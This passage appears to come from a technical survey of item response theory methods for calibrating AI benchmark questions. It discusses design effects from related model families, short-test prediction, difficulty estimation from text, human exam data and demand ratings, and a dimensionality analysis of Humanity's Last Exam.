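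Li and colleagues also checked how well the fitted equations describe the data, using the RMSEA, a statistic for which values under 0.05 count as good. The RMSEA was between 0.044 and 0.069 for ATLAS. For *tinyBenchmarks* it was in the hundreds, which probably means that the calculation failed. Yet *tinyBenchmarks* often predicted reasonable scores. Errors in the parameters of single questions partly cancel over a whole test, so a good score prediction is weak evidence that the estimated question difficulties are right.

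### How many independent models there are

Many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further, or merges, which combine the weights of several models. Kipnis and colleagues excluded merges but not fine-tunes. A fine-tune inherits most of what its base model learned, so the two will tend to miss the same questions.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they sample whole classrooms instead of single pupils. Suppose N models belong to families of m members each, and the answers of two relatives to a question have correlation ρ, beyond the agreement expected of any two models. In the variance of the question's success rate, each model then contributes its own variance plus a share ρ of it for each of its m − 1 relatives. The variance therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, and the data are worth only

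N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 1,000 entries in 50 families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/10.5, or about 95. Standard errors that ignore the families would be too small by a factor of about 3.2.

| Entries | Families | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 of 5 | 714 | 333 | 217 |
| 1,000 | 50 of 20 | 345 | 95 | 55 |
| 5,000 | 50 of 100 | 459 | 99 | 55 |

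The last two rows show that adding fine-tunes of the same base models hardly raises the effective number of models, which can't exceed the number of families divided by the correlation ρ. For 50 families and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 100. By the standards of human testing, 95 test-takers are roughly enough to estimate a Rasch difficulty to within half a logit, but well short of the 250 to 500 suggested for a two-parameter model.

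Families of unequal size reduce the effective number of models further. Li and colleagues' data for ARC, a set of science questions, included 321 models of the Mixtral family among 3,617. Suppose, very generously, that the other 3,296 are all independent and that ρ is 0.5 among the Mixtral models. If every entry counts equally, the 3,617 models provide only as much information as 238 independent models. Deleting the Mixtral family would raise this to 3,296. Giving the family a small total weight would do about as well and keep some of its information.

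The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement. A way to estimate it follows from the similarity measure in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025). They count how often two models are both right or both wrong, and correct for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

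If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, they would agree on 68% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a similarity of 0.69. Unrelated models also score above zero because some questions are hard for every model, so ρ has to correct for that baseline. For models of about equal accuracy, ρ is roughly the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by one minus the average between families. For example, averages of 0.7 and 0.4 would give a ρ of 0.5. This calculation requires only the response matrix and a list of base models.

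*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports a correlation of 0.992 between difficulties estimated from two separate groups of models. Model families also make this check less convincing than it looks, because relatives in both groups would have affected both sets of difficulties in the same way and raised the correlation. Assigning each family to a single group would be a stricter test. Similarly, a bootstrap should redraw whole families instead of single entries.

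Questions can be related too. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard and found evidence that some questions remain correlated after accounting for ability. Li and colleagues found that this correlation was limited on their five benchmarks, where between 0.2% and 2.1% of question pairs exceeded a common threshold. A similar check on pairs of models would show which model families are the problem.

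### MMLU with 6,544 entries

Takayama and Shimizu applied their method to MMLU by combining two public sources. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied the probability that each model gave to the correct option, and HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, supplied right-or-wrong scores. Of the 6,544 entries, 6,465 were only on the leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both, so 1.2% had HELM records. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the total is not a count of independently developed model families.

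HELM adds commercial models, such as a version of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. It has so few entries that the open models almost entirely determine the question parameters used to score the commercial models.

The 22 models in both sources tended to get higher ability estimates from their HELM records than from their leaderboard records, largely because the two sources score answers differently. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 gets 0.6 on the leaderboard, but full marks in HELM if it then picks that option. Treating each model's most probable option as its answer on the leaderboard removed much of the gap in average scores. A commercial model with only HELM records may therefore look more able than an equally good open model with only leaderboard records.

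Takayama and Shimizu plotted models' estimated ability against their average score on questions about high school government and politics. The points formed several curved bands, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral, an open model from the French company of the same name. If models differed only in ability, the points would lie close to a single curve. Models with similar average scores could get different ability estimates depending on their family, which suggests that the Mistral derivatives share strengths and gaps on particular questions. This is evidence that ρ is above zero in this data, but the plot doesn't show by how much.

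The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination. They explain that the two-parameter model estimates ability from this same weighted average, so the points have to fall near one curve. The merging therefore doesn't mean that the family differences went away.

The paper's standard errors for question parameters treat all entries as independent, and the paper warns that related models can violate this assumption. The N in its simulated 1/√N rule is therefore the effective number of models, which could be far below 6,544.

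Even with thousands of entries, some subjects could not be measured. The table shows four of the 57 subjects, with ability scaled so that leaderboard models have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Subject | Questions | With zero discrimination | Average discrimination | Median difficulty of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 5 | 1.93 | −0.9 |
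| High school psychology | 545 | 62 | 1.87 | −0.9 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 58 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 121 | 0.16 | 2.3 |

In high school psychology, the first principal component explained 64% of the variation in answers, about 13 times as much as the second. In high school mathematics, it explained 21%, less than twice as much as the second, so a single ability describes those answers poorly.

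The mathematics questions were also too hard for most models on the leaderboard. If abilities were normally distributed, only about 1% of the models would be above a difficulty of 2.3. A question can look uninformative because almost every model was guessing. It might still separate today's strong models well, but we can't tell from the leaderboard's records.

### Calibrating on weak models and testing strong ones

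Zhang and colleagues examined whether short tests still work for stronger models. They compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with 83 to 448 models. Some of the models, called sources, had answered every question. Each method had to predict the full scores of the remaining models, called targets, from their answers to only 50 questions.

In the first experiment, the sources were a random 75% of the models. In the second, the sources were the weakest half and the targets were the top 30%. Each experiment ran 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

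| Method, with 50 questions | Random targets | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT prediction from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| The same, combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Plain average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On random targets, all four alternatives clearly beat the plain average. The simple regression also beat both IRT methods, so choosing the questions carefully seems to matter less than learning how partial scores relate to full ones.

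On stronger target models, the regression's error was nearly three times that of the plain average. The regression was trained only on weak models, which probably pulled its predictions towards their scores. Adding questions did little to help, and with 200 its error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

The IRT methods held up much better, but they lost their advantage. With 200 questions, their errors were 3.0 and 2.5 points, both larger than the plain average's. A longer test reduces the noise in a model's ability estimate but doesn't correct errors in the calibration. For instance, if none of the weak models solved a question, their answers can't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them, so any estimate of a strong model's chance of solving it is a guess.

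Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It uses the sources' answers to predict the target's result on every question. If the predictions are higher for the tested questions than for the untested ones, the test was probably too easy, so the method lowers the plain average. Bad predictions add noise, but they don't bias the result in large samples. On stronger targets, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The gain was modest, at 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

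Zhang and colleagues' average results only partly support their conclusion that, even on random targets, no method beats a plain average over twice as many questions. On random targets, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50. The conclusion holds on stronger targets, where the plain average had an error of 3.1 points with 100 random questions and no method did better than 4.0 with 50.

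The experiment may also exaggerate the difficulty of extrapolation. It left out the models between the weakest half and the top 30%, although a developer testing a new model would normally have results from others only slightly weaker. Some of the IRT methods' extra error may also come from having fewer models to calibrate on. On the six benchmarks with 83 models, the weakest half is about 41 models, while a random 75% is 62.

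The researchers then found that almost every method except the plain average made better predictions for targets that resembled the sources. Relatedness between models therefore makes the score of one more fine-tune easy to predict, though it reduces the information about how hard a question is. Kipnis and colleagues tested *metabench* on a random tenth of the leaderboard. A low prediction error on such a test may partly reflect relatives of the test models among the calibration models.

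### Evidence that the short tests still work

Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on models released between December 30 and January 18, just before they published *tinyBenchmarks*, and found an average error of 1.9 points on MMLU. They warned that patterns of correct answers can change over time, and hoped that IRT would be less affected by this than clustering questions by the raw answers. Three weeks is a short period for testing this, and many of the models released in it may have been fine-tunes of older ones.

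Li and colleagues ran two harder tests of ATLAS on the ARC questions. In one, they calibrated without any Mixtral models and then tested all 321 of them. In the other, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. These are the results at the strictest stopping level:

| Models tested | Error in ability | Error in full score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
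| Mixtral family | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| Released later | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well. The errors in the full score support this better than the errors in ability. To measure the errors in ability, they compared the estimate from the short test with one from the full set of questions. Both estimates used the same calibration, so a mistake in it could affect both and go unnoticed. Later models are also not necessarily stronger, since people kept uploading small fine-tunes. A split at May 2024 also doesn't show how well the calibration would work for models released in 2026.

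The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In ATLAS, the error in the full score rose by about 38% for later models. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the error of the better of the two IRT methods was also about 42% higher for stronger targets. Li and colleagues find such an increase acceptable relative to the original error, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare the method with a plain average of random questions, which needs no calibration and doesn't get worse, and find that the method loses its advantage. The comparison with random questions is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a short test on a frontier model.

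*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method for predicting benchmark results from records in which different models have answered different questions. It tests the method in several settings, including with only one or eight new questions per model and task.

Some users need only the order of the models, which may survive a rough calibration. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, took about 100 leaderboard models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and tested them on translated versions of two benchmarks. They calibrated on 80% of the models, kept the half of the questions that IRT rated most informative, and checked whether that half ranked the remaining models in the same order as the full test. These are the median rank correlations:

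| Statistical model used to choose questions | Mathematics problems | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Two parameters | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Three parameters | 0.95 | 0.69 |

These correlations are high partly because the selected questions make up half of the full test, so the decline from top to bottom is more informative. With around 100 related models, choosing questions by difficulty alone worked best. Adding discrimination and guessing parameters made the selection worse, especially on MMLU, where each calibration covered only about 67 questions. Discrimination was also the least stable parameter when the same models answered the same questions in other languages.

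## Calibrating questions with information beyond right and wrong answers

Because independent models are scarce, several research groups also use the wrong options that models prefer, the wording of the questions, the answers of human examinees, or ratings of what each question demands. Each of these can reduce the number of models a calibration needs, but each also adds assumptions that the usual confidence intervals don't account for.

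### Which wrong answer a model prefers

Right-or-wrong scoring treats all the wrong options in a multiple-choice question alike. The nominal response model, which Bock published in 1972, gives each option its own curve. The chance that a model of ability θ chooses option k is

P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ exp(a_m θ + c_m)

where the sum runs over all options m. The number c_k sets how attractive option k is to a model of average ability (θ = 0), and a_k sets how its appeal changes as ability rises. Within each question, the a's add up to zero and so do the c's.

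In this invented question, every c is zero:

| Option | a | Weak model (θ = −1) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 8% | 54% |
| Near miss | 0.2 | 17% | 24% |
| Poor answer | −0.6 | 38% | 11% |
| Another poor answer | −0.6 | 38% | 11% |

When the strong model is wrong, it picks the near miss 53% of the time, compared with 18% for the weak model. Which wrong answer a model picks therefore gives some evidence about its ability.

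Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied this idea to 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They recorded the probability each model assigned to every option as the first token of its reply, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. They then added corrections for three tendencies that have little to do with ability, namely a model's general level of confidence, its bias toward certain answer positions, and how it guesses when a question is too hard.

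The researchers compared ability estimates for 48 of the models with their scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.87 for plain accuracy and 0.92 for the corrected model. Bock's original model, fitted to the same probabilities without the corrections, reached only 0.77, so it matched Arena's ranking less closely than plain accuracy did despite using richer data.

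On average, knowing which option a model chose added 101% to the Fisher information per question. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, and the standard error is one over its square root, so doubling it cuts the standard error by about 29%. But this gain is in measuring a model's ability, which a long benchmark already measures well, and it is an average over weak and strong models. In the invented question, the gain is 60% for the weak model but only 11% for a model that answers correctly 90% of the time, because the stronger model gives few wrong answers to analyze. The gain for frontier models is probably well below the average.

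In the experiment more relevant to calibration, Fei and colleagues drew random subsets of models of various sizes, estimated the question parameters from each subset, and used them to predict whether other models would answer correctly. Their method had the lowest prediction error at every subset size. They report that as few as five models gave useful parameters, and that about 40 gave results close to those of the full set. (The caption says 40 questions, presumably a slip for models.) The ordinary IRT models, which use only right-or-wrong answers, became unstable when the subsets were small.

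This success probably comes mostly from probabilities being less noisy than single answers. The extra options don't explain it by themselves, because they add parameters as well as data. A question with K options has 2(K − 1) parameters, and each model supplies K − 1 independent probabilities. With five models, that is 2.5 numbers per parameter, the same as for a two-parameter model with right-or-wrong scores. Probabilities also avoid some infinite estimates. If all 12 models choose the correct option but give it probabilities between 70% and 99%, the question's estimated difficulty is still finite.

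A model's probability of answering a question correctly gives roughly as much information as running the model on that question an unlimited number of times. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using them instead of right-or-wrong answers is as good as tripling the number of models. Only adding more models can reduce the error further.

The five-model result also came from favorable conditions. The full collection ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters and from 2019 to 2026 in release date, so five models picked at random would usually differ widely in ability, unlike five frontier models released around the same time. A right-or-wrong model with priors on its question parameters might also have performed better than the unstable ones used for comparison. As with the short tests, good predictions are weak evidence about the parameters of individual questions.

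Above all, the method needs comparable answer probabilities. Some services in this study returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and the researchers assigned a probability of zero to any option missing from that list. The method doesn't apply to open-ended questions or agent tasks, which have no fixed set of options.

### Predicting difficulty from the wording

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, estimate a question's difficulty from its text. They call this amortized calibration, because the cost of collecting answers is spread over all later questions. It has three steps:

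1. An open language model, Llama-3-8B, converts the text of each question into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding.
2. A linear formula turns the embedding e into a difficulty, b = w·e + w₀. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w that make the recorded answers most probable under the Rasch model, averaging over a normal distribution of abilities.
3. For a new question, the same formula gives a difficulty before any model has answered it.

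Answers to similar questions substitute for answers from the missing test-takers. The data covered 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. A single formula for the difficulty of all the questions has 4,097 numbers to estimate, compared with 217,268 if each question's difficulty were estimated separately.

The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The ordinary Rasch model averaged 0.85 on the data used for fitting and 0.83 on held-out answers, and the text-based difficulties came close to both figures. The two- and three-parameter models did no better than the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues attributed to the limited number of test-takers, even with 172.

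A held-out question from a familiar dataset has many close relatives among the questions used for fitting. Agent tasks are a harder case, because the problem statement may reveal little about the work involved. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested the method on four sets of coding tasks. They also tried an extended version that uses the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code, partly through ratings by a language model. These are the AUCs for tasks left out of the fitting:

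| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Problem statement, as in Truong and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| All task materials | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rasch model that has seen the answers | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

On GSO, a test of making programs faster, predictions based on the problem statement were worse than predictions that ignored differences between tasks. Using all the materials closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The bottom row is an unfair target because that model had already seen the answers it was predicting. When Ge and colleagues left out an entire benchmark, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.74, and they describe the resulting difficulties as "a coarse first estimate".

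A coarse estimate of a question's difficulty can still help if the analyst combines it with a few real answers. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Mislevy showed in 1988 that other information about questions can make calibration more precise and stable when responses are scarce. The analyst would center the prior for each question's difficulty on the predicted value.

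If 75% of models would solve a question, right-or-wrong answers from 12 models estimate its difficulty with a standard error of 0.67 logits. Adding a prediction of difficulty from the question's text, with a typical error of 1 logit, lowers the standard error to 0.55, as much as testing about five more models would. A prediction with a typical error of 0.5 logits would lower it to 0.40, equivalent to about 21 more models. The analyst has to know the size of the prediction error, though, and an error measured on old questions may be far too small for a new benchmark.

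### Borrowing difficulties from human examinees

Testing agencies have already calibrated the difficulty of questions on some exams using enormous numbers of people. An analyst who keeps those difficulties fixed only has to estimate the AI model's ability, so the number of AI models no longer matters.

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen did this in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language models* with 88 questions from TIMSS 2011, an international mathematics test for eighth-graders. The published parameters come from 56 countries and regions, with about 4,000 students each. They gave the questions to four models that can read images and placed the models on the same scale as the students. GPT-4V came first. Its interval was clearly above South Korea's on percentage correct, but the two intervals overlapped on the IRT scale.

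Even the IRT interval is probably too narrow. Fang and colleagues ran the test with 11 variations of the prompt and combined the 11 estimates as if they were independent, but all 11 came from the same 88 questions. Tests designed for humans also become less precise as AI models improve. If an AI model has a 50% chance of answering each of 88 questions correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability under the Rasch model is 0.21 logits. If the chance is 95%, the standard error rises to 0.49 logits.

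Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, used the official three-parameter values for the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. They tested ten models on 358 questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams, and also fitted a version with a separate ability for each of four subject areas. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both answered about 75% of the questions correctly, but their estimated mathematics abilities were −0.42 and 1.69. The difference is also clear without IRT, since their mathematics scores were 30% and 68%.

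Another pair of results is harder to explain. Llama 4 Scout answered 27% of the mathematics questions correctly and got an ability of 0.80, while Llama 4 Maverick answered 32% correctly and got −0.62. The three-parameter model can rank a system with a lower score above one with a higher score, depending on which questions each answered correctly. But a gap this large means that either the pattern of answers was very unusual or the calculation went wrong, and the published results don't show which.

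The Rasch model avoids such reversals because its ranking on a shared test depends only on the number of correct answers. Wrong difficulty estimates would still distort the gaps between the AI systems' estimated abilities, and they could change the ranking if the systems answered different questions.

### Whether models find the same questions hard as people do

Difficulty estimates borrowed from humans are valid for AI models only if questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. Fang and colleagues themselves call it "debatable" whether tests validated only on humans are valid for language models.

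Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared difficulties based on real students' results with Rasch difficulties from 21 language models. They found these rank correlations:

| Exam | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 |

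Having only 21 models lowers these correlations, but perhaps not by much. If difficulty estimates from these models were about as reliable as the MMLU results suggest for a panel of that size, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.37. The medical exam is an exception because, on three-quarters of its questions, more than 90% of the models answered correctly. The order of those questions therefore depends largely on which one or two models got them wrong. Still, more than 90% of the models answered correctly on 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students, so the models clearly didn't struggle where the students did.

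Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which estimated question difficulty on six datasets from between 4,354 and 5,870 Open LLM Leaderboard entries. Most correlations between these estimates and human-based measures, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, were weak or absent. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty on the school mathematics set GSM8K, but −0.08 on the harder set MATH. In *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder, difficulties estimated from 35 models had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings.

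Li, Chen and colleagues had real student results but few models. Kordi and colleagues had many models, but their measures of human difficulty were mostly indirect. Such measures, like an expert's rating or a school grade, may not predict well which questions people get wrong.

Some evidence favors the assumption. On the ENEM, mathematics was the hardest subject for both people and models, and the humanities were easier. Ge and colleagues cite work in which IRT difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people need for a task. So human difficulty may be a reasonable guide to broad groups of tasks that differ greatly, but a poor guide to the order of individual exam questions.

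### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use human concepts of difficulty but need no human test results. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the time a competent person would need. Each rubric defines a scale from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions per level. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the level the people agreed on.

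A model's ability on one scale is calculated from its own answers alone, so testing more models would not change it. For each level of a scale such as natural science knowledge, the researchers keep only the questions rated no higher on any other scale and calculate the model's success rate on them. They fit a falling curve through these rates and define ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B this was 4.3, based on 3,785 questions.

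This method also assumes that questions people consider demanding are harder for AI, but the assumption is easier to check here. If a scale is irrelevant to a model's performance, the model's success rate won't fall as the level on that scale rises. The success rates of the 15 models tested generally fell, though more steeply on some scales than on others.

The ratings also predicted success on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The predictors' AUC averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The AUC of a predictor using text embeddings fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.74 on new ones, so human-designed scales seem to transfer better than raw wording. GPT-4o, which produced the ratings, was the most predictable of the models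 tested, but it was also the most predictable under two methods that didn't use its ratings.

The calibration is weakest at the top of the scale, where frontier models are. The question set has few very hard items, and the strongest models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. To make the curves fall, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on that choice. Newer, stronger models would make this problem worse unless someone adds harder questions.

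### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Fixed options and each model's probabilities | A single ability drives the choice between options | A model's confidence or answering habits pass for knowledge |
| Text prediction | Many similar questions that models have already answered | Similar text means similar difficulty | Questions of an unfamiliar kind still get exact-looking difficulties |
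| Human calibration | Published question parameters from a large exam | People and models find the same questions hard | Models get precise abilities on a scale that doesn't suit them |
| Demand ratings | Rubrics, a reliable annotator and many questions at each level | The rated demands explain most failures | Faulty questions look like high demands, and top abilities are extrapolated |

Evaluators often have few methods to choose from. For a new set of coding tasks and a dozen commercial agents, there are no option probabilities and usually no human results. That leaves only text prediction and demand ratings, and the best published AUCs for new benchmarks are about 0.75.

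A dozen models are enough to test a borrowed scale, though they are too few to calibrate a single question. The analyst can correlate each question's borrowed difficulty with its success rate among the 12 models, which gives one data point per question. With 500 questions, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.38. The interval applies only to those 12 models, and noise in the success rates lowers the correlation somewhat. But a value near zero would show that the borrowed difficulties are of no use for these models, and the analyst could use a moderate value to decide how much weight to give them in a prior.

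## Humanity's Last Exam analysed with 29 models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject categories, including mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. Its makers kept only questions that the language models of the time could not answer reliably. Leaderboards report a score for each subject, which implies that subjects such as mathematics and chemistry are separate abilities in AI models.

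To check this, we need to test whether models that solve one chemistry question also solve the others more often than their general ability would predict. This depends on correlations between questions, which are harder to estimate from few models than question difficulty is. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tried this at Stanford University with 29 models in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*.

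### From 37 models to 29, and from 513 questions to 428

Sharma and colleagues used the 513 multiple-choice questions without images, about a fifth of HLE, because a program can score them. They gave each question once to 37 models. One model returned no valid answers, and seven others had too many missing answers because of content filters, failed requests and similar problems. The remaining 29 each gave valid answers to at least 95% of the questions. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, so those questions could not distinguish between them. Removing these left a response matrix of 29 models by 428 questions.

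The models seem to have favored wrong answers on the 85 questions rather than simply guessed, as we might expect in a question set selected for defeating language models. If 29 models guessed independently among six options, all of them would miss a given question only 0.5% of the time, or about three questions in 513. A question that none of the 29 models solved could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%, so some of the discarded questions might separate stronger models well.

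The researchers then fitted the two-parameter model by joint maximum likelihood. Depending on the random starting point, 14% to 26% of the questions got a discrimination above 5 because they split the 29 models almost perfectly. The researchers capped these values at 5. The starting point also changed absolute values such as the median difficulty, but not broad patterns such as which subjects were hardest and which models ranked highest.

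The fitted abilities had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the models' plain scores, which Sharma and colleagues take as confirmation that the fit worked. But both rankings come from the same answers, so this correlation also means that weighting the questions changed the order considerably. The two-parameter model weights questions by discrimination, so a question at the cap of 5 counts more than three times as much as one at the median of 1.49. The questions with the least trustworthy estimates therefore have the most influence on the ranking.

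### Why the correlation matrix was unusable

Confirmatory factor analysis is the standard way to test whether subjects are separate abilities. The analyst specifies which questions depend on which ability, then checks whether the correlations implied by this structure match the observed ones.

The 428 questions form 91,378 pairs, and the correlation for each pair is estimated from only 29 models. On average, about five models solved each question. If five models solve one question and five solve another, unrelated one, there is a 36% chance that no model solves both. For right-or-wrong answers, analysts normally use the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between two continuous traits assumed to lie behind the answers. When no model solves both questions, this estimate goes to −1, the strongest possible negative correlation.

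The results of 29 models can vary in at most 28 independent directions, so at least 400 weighted combinations of the 428 questions don't vary at all in the sample. Tetrachoric correlations can make this worse because the method estimates each pair separately, and the combined estimates can imply negative variances, which are impossible. The fitting procedure has to invert the correlation matrix, which amounts to dividing by these zero or negative variances. Sharma and colleagues found both kinds in their matrix and gave up on confirmatory factor analysis.

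*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a study of how language models fill in psychological questionnaires, contains an extreme case. For one questionnaire, only two models gave complete answers, and a single factor explained 100% of the variation. Any two models would give this result, because two points always lie on a line.

### Simulating a benchmark that measures one ability

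Sharma and colleagues switched to four statistics that don't require inverting the matrix. For one of them, they treated each question as a point whose coordinates are the results of the 29 models, and found the three directions in which the points vary most. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation along those directions.

That sounds negligible, but with so few models it is hard to know what a large value would be. The researchers therefore simulated the same analysis for a benchmark that measures only one ability:

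1. They gave 428 simulated questions the difficulties and discriminations fitted to the real ones.
2. They drew abilities for 29 simulated models from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the real estimates.
3. They generated right and wrong answers from the two-parameter equation and calculated the statistic.
4. They repeated this 500 times.

The results form a null distribution, the range of values to expect when there is no subject structure. Subject labels explained 3.1% of the variation in the simulated datasets on average, and more than 4.2% in only 5% of them. The real value of 3.5% is well within what would be expected without subject structure.

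Shuffling the eight subject labels among the questions would have been a simpler check, but a misleading one. Random labels would explain only about 1.6% (7/427) on average, with a cutoff no higher than about 3.3%, so the real value would have looked significant. The simulated benchmark gave a higher average, probably because the subjects differ in difficulty. The simulation keeps those differences, which shuffling would remove.

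The researchers also simulated benchmarks that measure separate abilities. They divided the subjects into two or three groups, gave each simulated model one ability per group, and varied the correlation between these abilities from 1 to 0. A statistic's power, or its chance of detecting structure that exists, is the share of datasets in which it passes its cutoff. The ranges below cover the versions with two and three groups.

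| Statistic | Average with one ability | HLE | Power, abilities correlated 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by subject labels | 0.031 | 0.035 | 33–37% | 79% | 100% |
| Extra correlation between questions in the same subject (Cohen's d) | 0.006 | 0.016 | 26–37% | 55–72% | 84–97% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.82 | 0.81 | 9–12% | 17–21% | 74–85% |
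| Median rank correlation between scores in two subjects | 0.68 | 0.43 | 13–14% | 26–31% | 80–97% |

### Which negative results are informative

The statistic based on subject labels would have detected abilities correlated at 0.7 in 97% of datasets. Its negative result is therefore good evidence that HLE does not measure abilities that distinct, at least if they follow the simulated groupings. The statistic would miss one case in five at a correlation of 0.8 and about two in three at 0.9, so the result is almost no evidence about whether HLE measures abilities that are nearly the same.

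The third statistic is much less informative. For the four subjects with at least 50 questions, ability in the subject correlated with overall ability at between 0.81 and 0.87. These values do not show whether the benchmark measures one ability or several. In simulations, even a benchmark with one ability gives a lowest correlation of 0.82 on average, and separate abilities correlated at 0.8 would go undetected about 80% of the time.

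The fourth statistic did reject a single ability. Models' rankings in different subjects had a median correlation of 0.43, and only 0.6% of the datasets simulated with a single ability had a median that low. The result remains significant after correcting for the four statistics tested. A median of 0.43 is typical of abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, but the statistic based on subject labels would almost certainly have detected those. So none of the simulated structures explains all four results.

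Sharma and colleagues conclude that the eight subjects don't behave like separate abilities, although model rankings shift somewhat from subject to subject. One possible explanation is that each subject involves a slightly different ability, but they didn't simulate this structure.

Another possible explanation is that the simulated models were too easy to rank. Most of the real abilities lie between −1.14 and −0.26, but there are outliers, including a version of GPT-4o at about −1.8. If outliers account for much of the spread, a normal distribution with the same spread places typical models further apart than they really are. Luck would then affect the real rankings more than the simulated ones. Drawing the simulated abilities from the 29 real estimates would test this.

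The null distribution also applies only to 29 models. Across all 36 models that gave any valid answers, subject labels explained 4.3% of the variation. This is slightly above the 4.2% cutoff, but that cutoff is for 29 models with nearly complete answers. The seven extra models had missing answers concentrated in particular subjects, which could create a false subject pattern.

All four statistics depend on HLE's own subject labels. If the questions measured two abilities that cut across subjects, such as recalling obscure facts and doing long calculations, this analysis would not reveal them.

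### Precision among the strongest models

Sharma and colleagues also examined how precisely the questions measure ability at different points on the scale. Under the two-parameter model, the test information (the Fisher information from all the questions together) at ability θ is

I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P)

where the sum runs over all questions and P is the chance that a model of ability θ answers the question correctly. A question is most informative when its difficulty equals the model's ability, where P is one half.

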